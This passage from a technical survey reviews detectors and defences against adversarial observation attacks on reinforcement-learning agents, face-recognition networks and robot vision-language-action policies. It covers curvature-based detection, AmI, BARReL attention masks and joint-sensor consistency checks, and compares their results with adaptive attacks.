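*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) examines the shape of the policy's loss around each observation. The loss is $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^*|s)$, where $a^*$ is the policy's most probable action at $s$.

The simpler detector adds random noise to the observation and measures the change in $J$. If $J$ were linear over such small distances, the average change would be zero for both clean and attacked observations, and only the spread could differ. In practice the averages also differed, which suggests that $J$ is curved even over these distances.

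The second detector measures curvature more directly. It takes a small step $\eta$ in the direction of the gradient's signs and computes the part of the change in loss that the gradient fails to predict:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - J(s) - \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i}\eta_i \approx \tfrac12\, \eta^\top H \eta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Suppose that a step of length $x$ raises the loss by $x$ at one observation and by $x - 5x^2$ at another. The slope at the start is 1 in both cases, so the gradient can't tell them apart. With $x = 0.1$, however, $\mathcal{L}$ is 0 at the first observation and −0.05 at the second.

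Attacked observations should have less negative curvature than clean ones because of how attackers find them. An attacker searches near the true observation for a point where the loss $J$ for the target action is low, usually with a penalty $D$ for moving further away. At a local minimum of $J + D$, the total curvature cannot be negative in any direction, so the curvature of $J$ alone can't fall below $-c$, where $c$ is the largest curvature of $D$. Clean observations don't come from such a search, and training adjusts the network's weights rather than its inputs, so strong negative curvature remains possible at clean observations.

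The prediction held, even though real attacks don't always reach a local minimum and FGSM takes only one step. $\mathcal{L}$ was negative and tightly clustered for clean observations, and clearly higher for attacked ones. In a ReLU network, the negative values must come from units that switch on or off during the step, because $J$ cannot curve downwards while the same units stay active.

The detector computes one gradient and evaluates the policy twice for each observation. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set both detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of clean observations and tested them on seven Atari games. The table gives the average share of attacked observations each detector caught.

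| Attack | Curvature detector | Random-noise detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% | 77.1% |
| DeepFool | 92.9% | 77.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 85.5% | 54.9% |
| Elastic net | 80.0% | 50.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted to the detector | 62.9% | 32.6% |

In the last row, the attacker tried to evade the curvature detector by adding $\mathcal{L}$ to the quantity that the attack minimises. In Seaquest, this cut detection from 72% to 38%. The search considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's effect on the policy, so an attacker who accepts a weaker attack might evade detection more often.

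A different adaptive attack, which imitates the logits of a clean observation, reduced a rival detector's success to under 2%, but the curvature detector still caught at least 86% of the attacked observations in every game tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that standard attacks are often easy to detect because they produce inputs that are unusually close to the decision boundary or that the model classifies with unusual confidence. An attacker who knows this can avoid producing either kind of input.

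Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when the attacker changes few frames. The smallest Breakout attack of Qu and colleagues changed about six frames out of 535. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that caught 63% of the changed frames would raise about four true alarms and five false ones.

### A detector for face recognition

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector, AmI, that uses the inner workings of a face-recognition network. Its "attributes" are facial features such as eyes and noses, so it explains the network's decisions without using input gradients.

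For example, the method finds the neurons that respond to noses by pasting other people's noses onto a face and recording which neurons change. It then pastes one nose onto many faces and records which neurons stay the same. Neurons recorded both times count as nose neurons. A second copy of the network amplifies the neurons for all the facial features and weakens the rest. If the original and the copy identify different people, the detector rejects the image. Tao and colleagues reported that it caught an average of 94% of attacked images across seven kinds of attack, and wrongly rejected 9.9% of ordinary ones.

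*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) describes an attack that reduced the AmI detector's detection rate to zero. The attack picks a wrong identity at random and creates a high-confidence adversarial image for it, using only the original network. It tries again until an image also passes the detector, which took a median of 25 attempts.

The detector could still catch most individual attacks. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, or a rejection rate of about 97%. A high rejection rate doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the detector and submits only the image that passes. Attacking an agent this way would be slower, since the attacker may need many attempts for each frame. Carlini expected an attack designed around the detector to need far less computation.

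Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, disputed Carlini's conclusion but also found that reproducing the original results required different detector settings for different attacks. The setting, $\beta$, controls how strongly the detector amplifies the chosen neurons. With the default of 60, the detector caught only 19% of one kind of patch attack, and they had to set $\beta$ to 8 to reproduce the published 97%. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune $\beta$ this way.

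With $\beta = 5$, the detector caught all the images that Ma and colleagues made with Carlini's code. But the attack had selected those images to pass the detector at $\beta = 60$. Ma and colleagues did not rerun the attack against $\beta = 5$ or report how many ordinary faces the detector rejects at that setting.

### Removing the perturbation

After detecting an attack, the agent still needs a way to choose its next action, and the detection may come too late. The ARB4WM agents carry a memory from frame to frame, and attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacks on the second half. Hickling and colleagues describe an early detector that predicts each frame from earlier frames and the agent's actions, then compares the prediction with the frame that arrives. If the two disagree, the agent can act on the prediction instead.

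Explanations can also help developers decide what to hide from an agent. Cheng and colleagues describe a defence for the contest in which one humanoid robot tries to block another. The defence compares lost and won episodes to find the moments when the opponent's tricks, such as pretending to fall, mislead the agent most, then hides the opponent from the agent at those moments.

*BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tried to remove the perturbation inside the policy network by placing a bottleneck attention module between the first two convolutional layers. The module uses learned attention maps, rather than gradients, to identify the image locations and feature channels that matter for the task. It adds 1,993 parameters to a network of about 2.2 million.

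When the policy runs, the defence multiplies the first layer's activations $f$ by the module's output $M$, entry by entry:

$$f_{\text{recovered}} = f \odot M.$$

The later layers then receive the product. Where $M$ is close to zero, the activations and any perturbation they carry almost disappear. In the earlier Atari illustration, the background accounted for 74% of the margin lost to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, so a perfect mask over the background would leave 26% of that loss. However, the attacker can still perturb the regions that matter, and the mask itself can be wrong because the module computes $M$ from the attacked observation.

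Bykovets and colleagues trained agents with PPO on three Atari games and attacked every tenth training frame with PGD. Agents trained without these attacks generally did not learn attention maps useful for recovery. The table shows average scores over ten episodes. In every column except the first, PGD attacked every frame with a budget of 0.05.

| Game | No attack | Same network, no recovery | Best network without recovery | With recovery |
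|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 96.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,826 | 253 | 504 | 687 |
| Space Invaders | 734.5 | 42 | 166.5 | 170 |

Multiplication clearly helped the network that used it, but that network compares less favourably with the best alternative. In Ms. Pacman, a plain network with neither attention nor adversarial training scored 504. In Space Invaders, a plain network with adversarial training did almost as well as the full defence. In Breakout, the agent still lost over 93% of its normal score.

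Recovery restored the original action in 36% of attacked observations in Breakout, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among the four actions. The rate was 22% in Ms. Pacman and under 3% in Space Invaders. Since the agent rarely returned to its original action in Space Invaders, its higher score there must come mainly from avoiding the attacker's action.

Bykovets and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker did not know about the multiplication step. An attacker who did know could include it when computing the gradient, because multiplication is differentiable. In ARB4WM, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered some of the reward lost to ordinary attacks, but much less when the attacker computed or approximated gradients through the cleaning step. Cleaning helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, possibly because smoothing blurred the thin pole.

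### Checking vision against the robot's joints

Attribution-based detectors and BARReL's attention maps both depend on an observation that the attacker has altered. A robot often also has joint sensors, which measure the positions of its joints independently of the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses these readings to check what the policy sees. It finds that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the policy's vision network represents the robot itself. Here again, the policies learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

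The defence works as follows:

1. From the joint readings, the robot's known shape and the camera's position, it calculates where the robot should appear in the image.
2. It compares the vision network's features in each part of the image with typical features of the robot and of the background. This gives a weight $p_k$ for how strongly part $k$ looks like the robot, and the weights sum to 1.
3. It computes the inconsistency
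$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k\, d_k^2},$$
where $d_k$ is the distance from part $k$ to the nearest place where the robot should be. A large $D$ raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm, it uses SmoothGrad to find the pixels with the most influence on $D$, ignoring the robot's expected position. It then makes the vision network ignore those parts of the image, one after another, until $D$ falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit.

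The last step uses an input gradient for defence, but it takes the gradient of the inconsistency score rather than of the robot's action. The map therefore highlights the parts of the input that make the two sources disagree.

The second source helped most against a natural-looking fake, in which the attack added a picture of another robot arm to the scene, much like the false ball in Pong. The table gives the AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones with OpenVLA. Deep kNN is a detector that flags unusual visual features.

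| Attack | Deep kNN | Joint-reading check |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of adversarial patch | 0.942 to 0.994 | 0.990 to 0.999 |
| Picture of a second robot arm | 0.781 | 0.974 |

On a real robot that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, a patch cut the number of successes from 19 to 5 out of 20 trials. The defence detected the patch in all 20 of its trials, and the robot succeeded in 16. In simulation, the defence hardly changed success rates when there was no attack.

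Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector and added $D$ to the patch's training objective. With a small weight on $D$, the patch worked but the detector caught it. A large weight made the patch harder to detect, but the patch then did little more harm than random noise. This test covered one kind of patch, one policy and one group of tasks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check could miss a patch that makes the policy misjudge an object without affecting its perception of the robot. The check also assumes that the joint readings are correct, so it offers no protection against an attacker who can change those as well.
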